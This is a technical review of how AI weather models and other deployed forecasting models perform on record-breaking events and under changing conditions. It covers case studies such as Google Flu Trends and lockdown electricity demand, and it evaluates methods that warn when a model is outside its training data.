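Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. ERA5 uses an older version of ECMWF's model and has a grid spacing of 31 km, compared with 9 km for the operational analysis. Over tropical land, monthly maximum temperatures are about one standard deviation lower in the operational analysis than in ERA5. The March 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan is clear in ERA5 but weak in the operational analysis.

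ERA5 and the operational analysis often disagree about whether a record occurred. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

This affects the April result. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of deterministic models for 2020 on a coarser grid. The table gives the typical error, in degrees, of forecasts made two days ahead for one fixed set of heat records chosen from ERA5.

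| Model | Error measured against ERA5 | Error measured against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

Both columns use the same forecasts and events, but HRES goes from clearly worst to clearly best. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged the networks against ERA5, judged HRES against its own analysis, and defined records separately in each dataset. Using that method in the repeat gives an error of 1.16 for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast, which reproduces their ranking.

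Selection by outcome does not cause this reversal, because it also appears among the cases in which GraphCast and HRES both forecast a heat record. In those cases, GraphCast had the smaller error when measured against ERA5, and HRES had the smaller error when measured against the operational analysis. Zhang and colleagues ran a check with the operational analysis as the truth for all models, but that is the dataset on which HRES does best.

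For wind, by contrast, HRES had smaller errors than all three networks on observed records, with either dataset. This is the firmest part of the April result, but it also depends on how researchers choose the events. When both HRES and a network forecast a wind record, the network was closer to ERA5.

The ensemble results also depend on which dataset serves as the truth, and a network does best when that dataset resembles its training data. In the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues, WeatherNext 2 had extra training on operational analyses, while the other three AI ensembles trained on ERA5. When the operational analysis served as the truth, those three generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble for temperatures at the old heat record, but mostly better for temperatures further above it. When Wessel and colleagues switched the reference to ERA5, the two Google ensembles lost most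 of their advantage. The physics-based ensemble then had the better Brier score for heat records three days ahead, and the AI ensembles had the better score three and a half days ahead. An earlier GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble on the ERA5 records of 2020.

Thermometer readings provide a more neutral test. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 weather stations and defined records from each station's own history. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, compared with 7% and 16% for WeatherGen. These results support the main finding, but with a smaller margin. About half of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. An average over a grid cell tends to miss the heat at a single thermometer, so without local correction,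 all of these ensembles will often underestimate record heat at a station.

### Better cyclone tracks, but winds still too weak

Tropical cyclones are harder to forecast than temperature, which is fairly easy because it varies smoothly from place to place. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tested AI ensembles on 178 storms that reached hurricane strength, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. The storms were severe but not necessarily record-breaking.

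For each storm, the researchers turned the positions forecast by an ensemble's members into a probability map and measured how much of the probability lay where the storm went. In 2025, FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, did better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms scored, and the operational GenCast did better for 78%. The researchers could score a storm only if at least ten members of every ensemble produced it at five or more lead times, which excluded the storms that the models most often failed to predict. This probably did not favour the AI ensembles, since on average 79% of FGN's members produced a given storm, compared with 66% of ECMWF's.

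Both AI ensembles still underestimated the strongest winds. The averaging that weakens deterministic forecasts cannot be the cause, because the researchers took the highest wind in each member before averaging over members. They chose storms that became strong, which makes even a good forecast look weak, but ECMWF's ensemble forecast the same storms and stayed within 10% of the operational analysis.

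The training data are a likelier cause. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds even more than the AI ensembles do. Both networks trained first on ERA5 and then on operational analyses, but their storms remained closer in strength to ERA5's. If this explanation is right, the networks reproduced storms that were too weak in their data, and the error does not show that they are unable to forecast storms stronger than those they trained on. The study does not prove this explanation, because it did not retrain the networks on better data.

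The AI ensembles got the relation between wind and pressure nearly right. The rank correlation between storms' lowest pressure and strongest wind was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis. FGN's training scores each variable at each place separately, so it does not directly reward getting this relation right.

All of these tests started from storms that existed. They show nothing about how often the ensembles predict a cyclone that never forms.

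### The verdict of the November 2026 review

Messori and colleagues searched the peer-reviewed literature on 30 October 2026 and concluded that physics-based models still perform better on record-breaking events. They excluded preprints, so their conclusion does not take either of the October ensemble studies into account. They mention contrasting results in unpublished work and say that testing AI ensembles on record-breaking events is a priority.

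Their main evidence is the April study, which they call the most comprehensive test available. They also draw on detailed studies of single events, which the dispute about scores does not simply cancel:

- In the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES at individual places but worse over the whole region and period. At short lead times HRES was more accurate, although this was not so in ordinary summers.
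- In December 2022, a cold front crossed the high plains of the United States and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. AI models predicted its timing and position three to four days ahead better than physics-based models did, but they did not reproduce the sharp drop.
- In the record rainfall in Henan, China, in July 2021, GraphCast placed the rain better than HRES did, but its totals were too low even in forecasts that began as the rain started.

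In the last two cases, the AI models predicted timing and location well but magnitude poorly. Some of the error in magnitude comes from the smoothing in a forecast of the average, but it affects anyone who acts on a single-valued forecast, whatever its cause. By contrast, the review includes an AI ensemble that gave better probabilities than ECMWF's for the June 2023 heatwave in northern China, though the average of each ensemble was too cool in the northeast.

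The review and the October studies are therefore mostly compatible, because they mainly assess different kinds of forecast. They conflict only if we apply the review's verdict to AI ensembles, and the review had very little evidence on how well those forecast record-breaking weather.

### One year of weather and many local records

Both October ensemble studies draw their main results from 2022, the April study uses 2018 and 2020, and the two rescoring studies each rank the models on a single year. The error bars look small because there are millions of grid values, but a year has a limited number of large heatwaves, and a few of them can determine the result for a whole region. In Australia and the rest of the southern mid-latitudes, for instance, WeatherGen was only 1–2% better than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting heat records.

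The studies also provide little evidence about rain, which matters most for the town beside the river. The April study excluded rain because ERA5's rainfall has large regional errors, and neither October ensemble study included it. The June rescoring study found that GraphCast outperformed HRES on record daily rainfall, but only in potential skill and on a grid too coarse to show a cloudburst over one valley.

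Some of the records may not have exceeded the models' training data for the same location. Wessel and colleagues defined records from data up to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the archived forecasts for 2022 had trained on data through 2021. A temperature higher than any up to 2017 could already have occurred at the same place in 2019, for example. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by including the years up to 2021 in their historical data.

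The record-breaking weather in these studies may still resemble weather from other places in the training data. A successful forecast may then come from translocation, the use of patterns learned from one place in another. That is just as useful to the people affected, but it does not show that the network could forecast heat beyond anything in its training data. None of these studies sorts its records by whether similar weather had occurred elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues point to retraining without the extreme events, as in the cyclone-removal experiment, as a way to find out how much the forecasts depend on such examples.

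## Models in use when conditions changed

When conditions change around a model that people rely on, several usually change at once. Three of the best-measured cases involve regressions rather than neural networks, so this kind of failure is not unique to networks.

### Google Flu Trends

From 2008, Google used people's searches to estimate the share of doctor visits in the United States that were for flu-like illness, a figure the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually reports about two weeks late. Google's developers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 CDC data points, and built a regression on 45 of those terms.

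*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes how Google Flu Trends failed. The system missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the normal flu season, and Google updated it that year. From August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and more than double the CDC's figures in early 2013. Their average error was 56% larger than that of a simple projection from the CDC's older figures. Combining Google's estimates with that projection gave an error 25% smaller than the projection alone, so the searches still contained useful information.

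One of three explanations Lazer and colleagues discuss is that, with so many candidate terms, some were bound to rise every winter for reasons unrelated to flu. The developers had removed terms about high school basketball by hand, and Lazer and colleagues call the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". This explanation fits the failure in 2009, when flu spread outside winter, but it explains the later overshoot less well.

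The estimates stayed too high for two years, and the system had worked adequately during earlier flu scares. Both facts count against another explanation, that alarming news led healthy people to search for flu.

Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely explanation. Google reported in June 2011 that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Either change could increase flu-related searches even if flu had not increased, which would be a concept shift. Searches for flu treatments did rise and fall with the system's errors, but Google never published the 45 terms, so outsiders could not test this explanation directly.

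### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

The French lockdown of March 2020 had a known start date and a clear cause. The electricity company EDF forecasts national demand with a generalised additive model, a regression that adds up a smooth curve for each input. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) fitted such a model to data from January 2012 to August 2019, then tried several ways of updating it. The table shows the average error as a percentage of demand.

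| Model | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Fine-tuned on lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Kalman filter without a break | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter with a break on 16 March | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Corrected with Italian data only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |

The Kalman filter adjusts the weight of each curve after every new observation. It normally does this slowly, so it hardly helped until the researchers let the weights change abruptly when the lockdown began.

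The lockdown changed how much electricity people used on a given weekday in given weather, which is a concept shift. It did not affect two of the model's main inputs, the calendar and the temperature. Demand one day and one week earlier, which were also inputs, did fall, but the model combined them using an outdated rule. For example, it had learned that demand jumps from Sunday to Monday, but during lockdown demand every day was much like a Saturday's. Fine-tuning on lockdown data changed almost nothing except the weights on earlier demand.

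On the first two days of the French lockdown, there was hardly any French lockdown data to learn from, but Italy had locked down a week earlier, and a correction learned there cut the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. Over the first month, the best updates that used French data reduced the percentage error by a little over 40%. In the second month, they brought it close to its earlier level. By then the Italian correction was increasing the error, because Italian demand had recovered faster than French demand.

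Experts at EDF corrected the model's forecasts, so grid planners did not face these errors. The test also used measured temperatures, which a forecaster would not have in advance.

Updating a model can also worsen its forecasts if the change is temporary. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes year-ahead forecasts for France and Germany that took their starting level from demand during the lockdown. A few weeks of new data could not show whether the drop would last. Demand soon recovered, but the forecast level stayed unrealistically low for much of the year.

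Another option is to add an input that reflects the change, such as paved area in the river model. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) did this for New York City with data on people's movements, and needed very few lockdown observations to calibrate the correction.

### A risk score for five million patients

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients by their risk of dying or going to hospital within 90 days. The scores come from a logistic regression trained on 2016 data and in use since January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for December of each year and checked what happened to the patients by the following March. They counted the top 10% as high-risk.

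| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Patients who died or went to hospital | The same among high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18.3% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% |

The model ranked patients about as well in 2020 as in 2016, although the last column seems to show it performing worse. The high-risk group contained 48% of all cases in both years. Cases had become about a fifth rarer, which alone would lower 18.3% to about 14.5%.

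Both the inputs and their relation to the outcomes probably changed. Kolla and colleagues found marked shifts in 19 inputs, including clinic visits, telehealth use and laboratory tests. The average predicted risk was the same in 2020 as in 2016, but the share of patients who died or went to hospital had fallen, which points to a concept shift. Kolla and colleagues did not measure changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. When they removed the shifted inputs and refitted the model to 2016 data, the decline in performance was no smaller.

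They link the decline mainly to the pandemic, and they found no significant decline between 2016 and 2018. But about two-thirds of the fall after 2018 had already happened in the scores from December 2019, and most of the 90 days that followed came before the first US lockdowns. Their analyses compare 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, so neither isolates the fall between 2018 and 2019. Changes in diagnosis or record-keeping, which they mention as possible causes of a change in outcome rates, might explain that fall better than the pandemic does.

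The study has only one score per patient per year, so it cannot show how many weeks or months of new data a model would need for retraining. Rescaling the probabilities would not help, because the same patients would still be in the top 10%. To get back to 18.3% at the 2020 rate of illness, a retrained model would have to place about 62% of cases in the top 10%, instead of 48%.

In other clinical models too, the ranking of patients stayed more reliable than the predicted probabilities. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* followed a model through three pandemic waves in Barcelona. The model's ability to rank patients did not change significantly, but its average predicted risk of death rose from 18.1% to 23.5% while actual mortality stayed near 20%. In *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool*, a COVID-19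 model performed only modestly worse on 2,892 later admissions, except that fewer of the patients it flagged had the predicted outcome.

Some tools keep working when conditions change. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) followed a hospital tool for blood-culture tests from October 2021 to September 2022. The tool had never been trained on patients with COVID-19, and treatment rules changed month by month, but its accuracy did not drift. Hospitals have less reason to publish a result like this than a failure, so published cases probably exaggerate how often models fail. Few people check for drift. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of AI for antibiotic resistance, found only one study that had measured drift as it happened, and that study did find it.

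### Training on earlier years and testing on later ones

Published successes are scarce, but researchers can take any dataset with dates, train a network on the early part and test it on the rest. The best-known collection of such tests is *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022). The table shows how ordinarily trained networks did on held-out examples from the training years and on examples from later years.

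| Task | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student from a school portrait | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from a satellite image | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (a ranking score, where 50% is chance) | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| Topic of a news story from its headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

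Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, although the six drops in the table average about 15% in relative terms. They tested 13 training methods, including several designed for changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

Wild-Time cannot be used to estimate how often models fail over time, because Yao and colleagues chose only datasets on which performance dropped substantially. The drop also does not always grow with time. Networks trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

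Yao and colleagues attributed the drop to the shift itself, after further experiments in which they trained models on both periods. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026), however, argues that part of the drop arises because later examples are harder for any model, even one that has adapted.

One way to separate the effect of the time gap from the difficulty of the test year is to compare each model with one trained on that year. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) did this for language models, subtracting the error of a model trained on text from the test year. The remaining error grew with the gap between the training and test years, so the test year's difficulty cannot fully explain the error. The remaining error was also larger when models trained on earlier text predicted later text than in the reverse direction. A test that mixes up the years will therefore make models look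 better at predicting the future than they are.

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared many kinds of network on school portraits, product reviews and research papers. The networks that were most accurate within the training period lost accuracy fastest afterwards, apparently because they relied on details that soon went out of date. Networks that reused a pretrained model without altering it started out less accurate but declined more slowly. Their slower decline may be partly due to the pretraining data, which came from large modern collections that could include images or text like those in the test years.

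### Foundation models for time series

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on many series that can forecast new ones from their recent values without further training, which makes it attractive when the local record is short. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared such models with classical methods on 30 datasets. Classical methods needed 5% of the local data or less to beat the foundation models on six datasets, and at least 20% on eight. The foundation models stayed ahead on the other 16.

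Many of these models have a built-in defence against some kinds of shift. They subtract the mean $m$ of the recent values $x$, divide by their standard deviation $s$, and reverse both steps at the end:

$$f(x)=s\,g\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right)+m$$

Here $g$ is the network. If every recent value doubles and then rises by 100, the network receives the same numbers as before, and the forecast also doubles and rises by 100. A lasting change in level or scale therefore does little harm once the recent values reflect it. Even if $g$ has an upper limit, the limit on the forecast moves with the recent data, unlike the fixed 73 mm limit of the Swiss LSTM. But this does not help when a flood arrives after weeks of low flow.

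*Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested two such models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on road traffic. In each of three datasets, it compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with quieter hours, and one group of road sensors with another. The models did as well or better after the shift in seven of the nine comparisons. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because quiet traffic is easier to predict and weekends are not really a new process.

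The clearest failure came on weekends in San Diego, where errors were up to 29% larger than on weekdays. The models received 512 readings at 15-minute intervals, or 5.3 days, so a forecast for Saturday morning had no previous weekend to copy. This may be part of the reason, but the models received an even shorter history in the other two datasets and coped with weekends there. (Those forecasts reached only one hour ahead, compared with three in San Diego.)

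Simple baselines were sometimes more accurate than foundation models even without a shift. On Los Angeles traffic speeds, the historical average had an error of 4.19 miles per hour, compared with 4.65 for Chronos-2. Networks trained on the local roads beat both foundation models in all three datasets.

Models forecast less accurately while conditions are changing than afterwards. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three foundation models on traffic speeds. The average error was about 3 miles per hour overall but reached 11 while traffic was switching between flowing freely and jamming. During these switches, the models' ranges, which should have contained the true speed 90% of the time, did so as little as 55% of the time. Ranges drawn from each sensor's own history contained it more often during switches,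 though forecasts made this way were much less accurate overall. In simulated series, *SynForecast* (2026) likewise found that a jump strongly affected a network if it fell within the network's 18 most recent values, but hardly at all if it came earlier.

### Did the models train on the answers?

Foundation models train on so much data that it may well include the series used to test them. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data used by 22 models. Of the 401 datasets they found, only 6% had never been used to train any of the models.

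A shock affects many series at once, so a model can learn about it from other series even when the test series is left out of the training data. Meyer and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the S&P 500 share index in 2020 without showing it that index. The training data contained 484 series, including only seven other share indices, which ran to December 2019 for one version of the network and to December 2020 for another. Until 1 May, the version trained on the 2020 index data had an average error of about 190 points, compared with about 217 for the other. After that, they were equally good.

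They also cite an experiment on public transport in Madrid, in which a similar overlap cut the error for metro journeys by about 43%. This is like translocation, except that the helpful examples come from the period being forecast, so a real forecaster would not have them. A foundation model's good forecasts of the 2020 lockdowns would therefore prove little unless all its training data ended before them.

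Researchers can avoid the problem by using simulated series, as *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) does, or by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist, as the platform *TS-Arena* (2025) does. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach in a live test of forecasts of activity on 400 software projects on GitHub. By mid-February 2026, four foundation models ranked in the top four places, ahead of all the classical methods. But on the score for probabilities, even the best of them, TimesFM, typically did slightly worse than always forecasting zero.

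In June 2026, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LiveHouse-TS*, ran a broader live test on ten datasets that included weather, prices and river flow. Most of the eight foundation models beat the four classical methods, but Toto came last on one measure of single-valued forecasts, and TimesFM ranked below the classical method ARIMA on probabilistic forecasts.

The models also ranked differently than in older benchmarks. Chronos-2 ranked first in three benchmarks with fixed historical data but near the bottom of the foundation models for live probability forecasts. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to changing conditions. But TimesFM had the best probability forecasts in *Impermanent* and the worst of the foundation models in *LiveHouse-TS*, so the ranking may depend as much on the choice of data, or on how each benchmark extracts probabilities, as on robustness to change.

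The individual forecasts reveal more about sudden change. When fine-particle pollution rose sharply, several foundation models predicted too small a rise, and ARIMA's forecast stayed near the old level. On the Potomac River, the flow fell quickly just after the forecasts began, and the forecasts from all the methods that Wen and colleagues highlight stayed too high. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found the same tendency in simulations, where two foundation models overestimated how long conditions would persist and failed suddenly when the process switched.

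## Tests of methods that warn when a model is outside its data

A bad forecast does less harm if its users know in advance not to rely on it, and researchers have proposed many ways to detect that a model is outside its data. A warning can mean that the inputs are unfamiliar, that the relation between inputs and output has changed, or that the prediction is wrong. Any of these can be true without the others, as some cases from the river show:

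| Case | Unfamiliar inputs? | Changed relation? | Wrong prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary storm, 200 days after a record for sunshine | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An ordinary storm on a newly paved hillside | No | Yes | Yes |
| A 150 mm storm, when the training data stop at 90 mm | Yes | No | Probably |
| A repeat of the 183 mm flood in the training data, for a network that cannot output more than 73 mm | No | No | Yes |

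People in a town at risk of flooding want to know whether a prediction is wrong. Nobody can compute its error before the flood, so every method that warns of an error in advance relies on indirect evidence.

### A network's own confidence

A classifier gives a probability for each possible answer, which looks like a built-in warning. The network first computes an output $f_k$ for each class $k$, and a function called softmax turns these outputs into probabilities:

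$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the outputs. Suppose a ReLU network sorts days into "flood" and "no flood", and beyond its last bend the difference is $0.04(r-80)$, where $r$ is the rainfall in millimetres. The probability of a flood is then 60% at 90 mm, 94% at 150 mm and 99.98% at 300 mm. This growing confidence is reasonable, but if the difference were $-0.04(r-80)$ instead, the network would give a 99.98% probability of no flood at 300 mm.

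In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this happens in general. When almost any input is multiplied by a growing number, it eventually reaches a region where every $f_k$ is a straight line. The gap between the largest output and the others then grows without limit, and the probability of one class approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes. Dividing all the outputs by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that the input must be larger before this happens.

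They also tested this on images of random noise, multiplying the pixel values until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The typical factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

The network trained on photographs was also overconfident on images with ordinary pixel values. Its confidence averaged 95% on new photographs of the same kinds of object, but still 80% on house numbers and 83% on noise. Hein and colleagues then trained it to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Its confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers. It stayed at 76% on photographs of other kinds of object, which were more like the training data.

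A deterministic network gives no estimate of its confidence, and its output can look normal even when its input is meaningless. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) started a weather network from random numbers instead of a real atmosphere, and within a few six-hour steps it produced smooth, coherent weather maps. The output did give a warning in another test, in which they added noise that also shifted the average of each variable, and the forecasts soon became obvious nonsense.

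### Distance to the training data

A more direct approach is to measure how far a new input is from the training inputs. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, do this for models that map environmental quantities, in the following steps:

1. Rescale every input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data.
2. Multiply each input by its importance to the model, for example by how much the error grows when someone shuffles that input's values.
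3. Find the distance from the new point to the nearest training point.
4. Divide it by the average distance between training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.

In the illustration, the new point is 114 units from the nearest training point, and the average distance between training points is 124 units, so the index is 114/124, or 0.92.

The method uses cross-validation to decide when the index is too large. For every training point, it calculates the index using only training points from other folds (the groups of data that cross-validation holds out in turn). The threshold is the largest of these values after outliers are removed. New points with an index below the threshold form the "area of applicability", where the model's cross-validation error should hold on average.

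Meyer and Pebesma tested the area of applicability on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. In the task they describe in detail, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it. Across all the tasks, the errors inside the area matched the cross-validation errors on average, while those outside were much larger. Within the area, the index explained an average of only 21% of the variation in error.

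The size of the area depends on how the modeller holds data out. When the training points were clustered, random folds gave a small area with a true error of 0.022, while holding out whole clusters gave a much larger area with a true error of 0.046. The same choice arises with daily river data, because a day held out at random usually has a nearly identical day next to it in the training set.

A single nearby training point is weaker support than a crowd of them. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore count how many training points lie within the threshold distance. They tested this on a similar simulated map:

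| | Randomly placed training points | Clustered training points |
|---|---|---|
| True error over the whole map | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| True error inside the area of applicability | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| Share of the map inside the area | 90% | 96% |
| Variation in error explained by the nearest distance | 57% | 40% |
| Variation in error explained by the count | 74% | 71% |

The first three rows imply errors of roughly 0.3 and 0.4 outside the area, so the warning covered a small part of the map where the model was much less accurate.

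These conditions favour a distance measure because the simulated quantity was an exact function of the inputs, so most errors came from gaps in the training data. In real data, errors also come from noise and missing inputs, which distance does not measure. Both studies also used random forests rather than neural networks, and a random forest's predictions stay constant beyond the range of the training data.

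Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that a large distance from the training data does not always mean a large error. Rocha and colleagues go further and argue that distance can be misleading about which questions can be answered from the data. They trained networks on $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ for points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and tested them between 2.2 and 4 units. The function repeats whenever $x^2+y^2$ grows by $2\pi$, so anyone who knew this could work out the values at 56% of the test points from the training data. On average, these points were farther from the training data than the other 44%.

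A distance warning on the 56% of points was correct as a warning about the networks' predictions, although Rocha and colleagues call it false. The networks did not have the rule, and their average error was 4.43 on those points and 4.21 on the rest.

The index is even worse at detecting the change to the paved hillside. If the paved area is not an input, paving does not affect the distance at all. If it is an input but never varied in 40 years, its standard deviation is zero, so the index cannot divide by it. The model also cannot have learned to give it any importance, so the index would give no weight to the one input that had changed.

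### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another common warning comes from training several networks on the same data with different random starting weights. Where the data determine the answer, the networks should agree, and elsewhere they may differ. For $M$ networks with predictions $f_i$ and average prediction $\bar f$, the disagreement is the variance of the predictions. It is one part of the average squared error:

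$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The last term is the networks' disagreement, which can be computed in advance. The term before it is their shared error, and computing it requires the outcome $y$. If three networks forecast 58, 60 and 62 mm and the river reaches 110 mm, the disagreement is 2.7 and the shared squared error is 2,500.

Networks of the same design often make the same error because they extrapolate in the same way. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of ReLU networks on a function that falls with the square of the distance from a centre, then tested it at new distances. The networks' predictions all continued in straight lines in the same direction. The average error was 2.42, and the disagreement between the networks was 9% of that. For the river, an ensemble of networks that all have output limits near 73 mm would agree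 closely on a value far below a 183 mm flood.

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, tested how well disagreement between models works as a warning on real rivers. They trained ten LSTMs on 1980–2005 data from 269 catchments in western Canada and tested them on data from 2013–2022. They divided the typical error size by the spread of the ten predictions. The spread does not cover measurement errors in the flow, so a ratio somewhat above 1 would not be surprising.

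| Test days | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flows | 2.1 |
| Flows above the 90th percentile of the training years | 5.7 |
| Flows above the 99th percentile | 10.4 |
| Flows above the training maximum (603 days) | 17.9 |

The last rows may exaggerate the problem, because they select days by the measured flow. Gallant and Wilson also sorted the days by predicted flow, which reduces this effect. The ratio still rose, from 2.1 to 4.3 for the highest tenth of predictions. Multiplying the spread by a constant would not fix this, because when the spread doubled, errors were about two and a half times as large.

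Ranking the days by how much the networks disagreed put them in nearly the right order of error. Ranking them by predicted flow alone worked almost as well, so much of the first ranking's success came from a pattern hydrologists already know, that errors are larger when the river is high.

Agreement between networks has also ranked performance well on images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) covers methods for estimating how well models do on unfamiliar data without the correct answers. On two collections of unfamiliar images, agreement scores had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 with actual performance, even though the networks' confidence was badly calibrated there. These scores can help someone choose between models, but they do not give the size of the error in a particular forecast.

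The method can fail without any extreme event if the networks share a bias. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to imitate simulations of a car's bumper beam in a crash. At one point on the beam, the correct value fell within two standard deviations of the average prediction only 5% of the time, compared with about 95% for a well-calibrated band with normal errors. In three other test runs, one badly trained network disagreed with the other nine, which widened the band, and it then contained the correct value about two-thirds of the time.

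Using more varied networks should help, but different models can still share errors. In a test of models that simulate users' answers, *Wrong Together* (2026) found that 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all the models.

Researchers can also make an ensemble from one weather network by slightly changing the starting state. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, compared four ways of doing this on three networks. The choice of network mattered more than the way of changing the starting state, and models built to give probabilities remained ahead. This is what we would expect if much of the error is in the network itself, since every member then shares it. (Ensembles trained on probabilities, like those that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested on record heat, have an advantage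 because their training rewards a realistic spread.)

### Drift in the inputs

A drift test compares a whole batch of recent data with older data, whereas distance and disagreement give a warning about one prediction at a time. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) describes several drift tests that need only inputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of one input. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the similarity of inputs within each batch with their similarity between batches. A third method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and finds no drift if the classifier does no better than guessing.

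Banks often use the population stability index. They divide an input's values into bins and compute

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of old data in bin $i$ and $q_i$ the share of new data. A common rule treats a value above 0.2 as drift. If heavy storms rise from 10% to 20% of rainy days, the index with two bins is only 0.08, so the rule would not raise an alarm even though heavy storms have become twice as common.

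In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested label-free monitoring on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. The index for the inputs rose by up to 1.84 when Solozobov altered the borrowers' data, but every measure stayed exactly the same when only the relation between those data and repayment changed.

That zero would occur with any dataset, because the monitors use only the inputs and the model's predictions, which themselves depend only on the inputs. If the same borrowers apply but more of them default, nothing the monitors measure changes. The same is true of the paved hillside, and a more sensitive test would not help in either case.

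Input tests also raise alarms about harmless changes. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in use, in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. With enough data, a test can detect a difference too small to affect the forecasts. In the loan data, natural drift eventually pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum, so the score could no longer show any new problem.

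### Drift in the errors

Detecting a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes requires comparing predictions with outcomes. Two well-known methods are DDM, which raises an alarm when the running error rate climbs well above its lowest level, and ADWIN, which compares the average error in older and newer parts of a sliding window. Both have to wait for the outcomes, which Solozobov says typically takes 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans.

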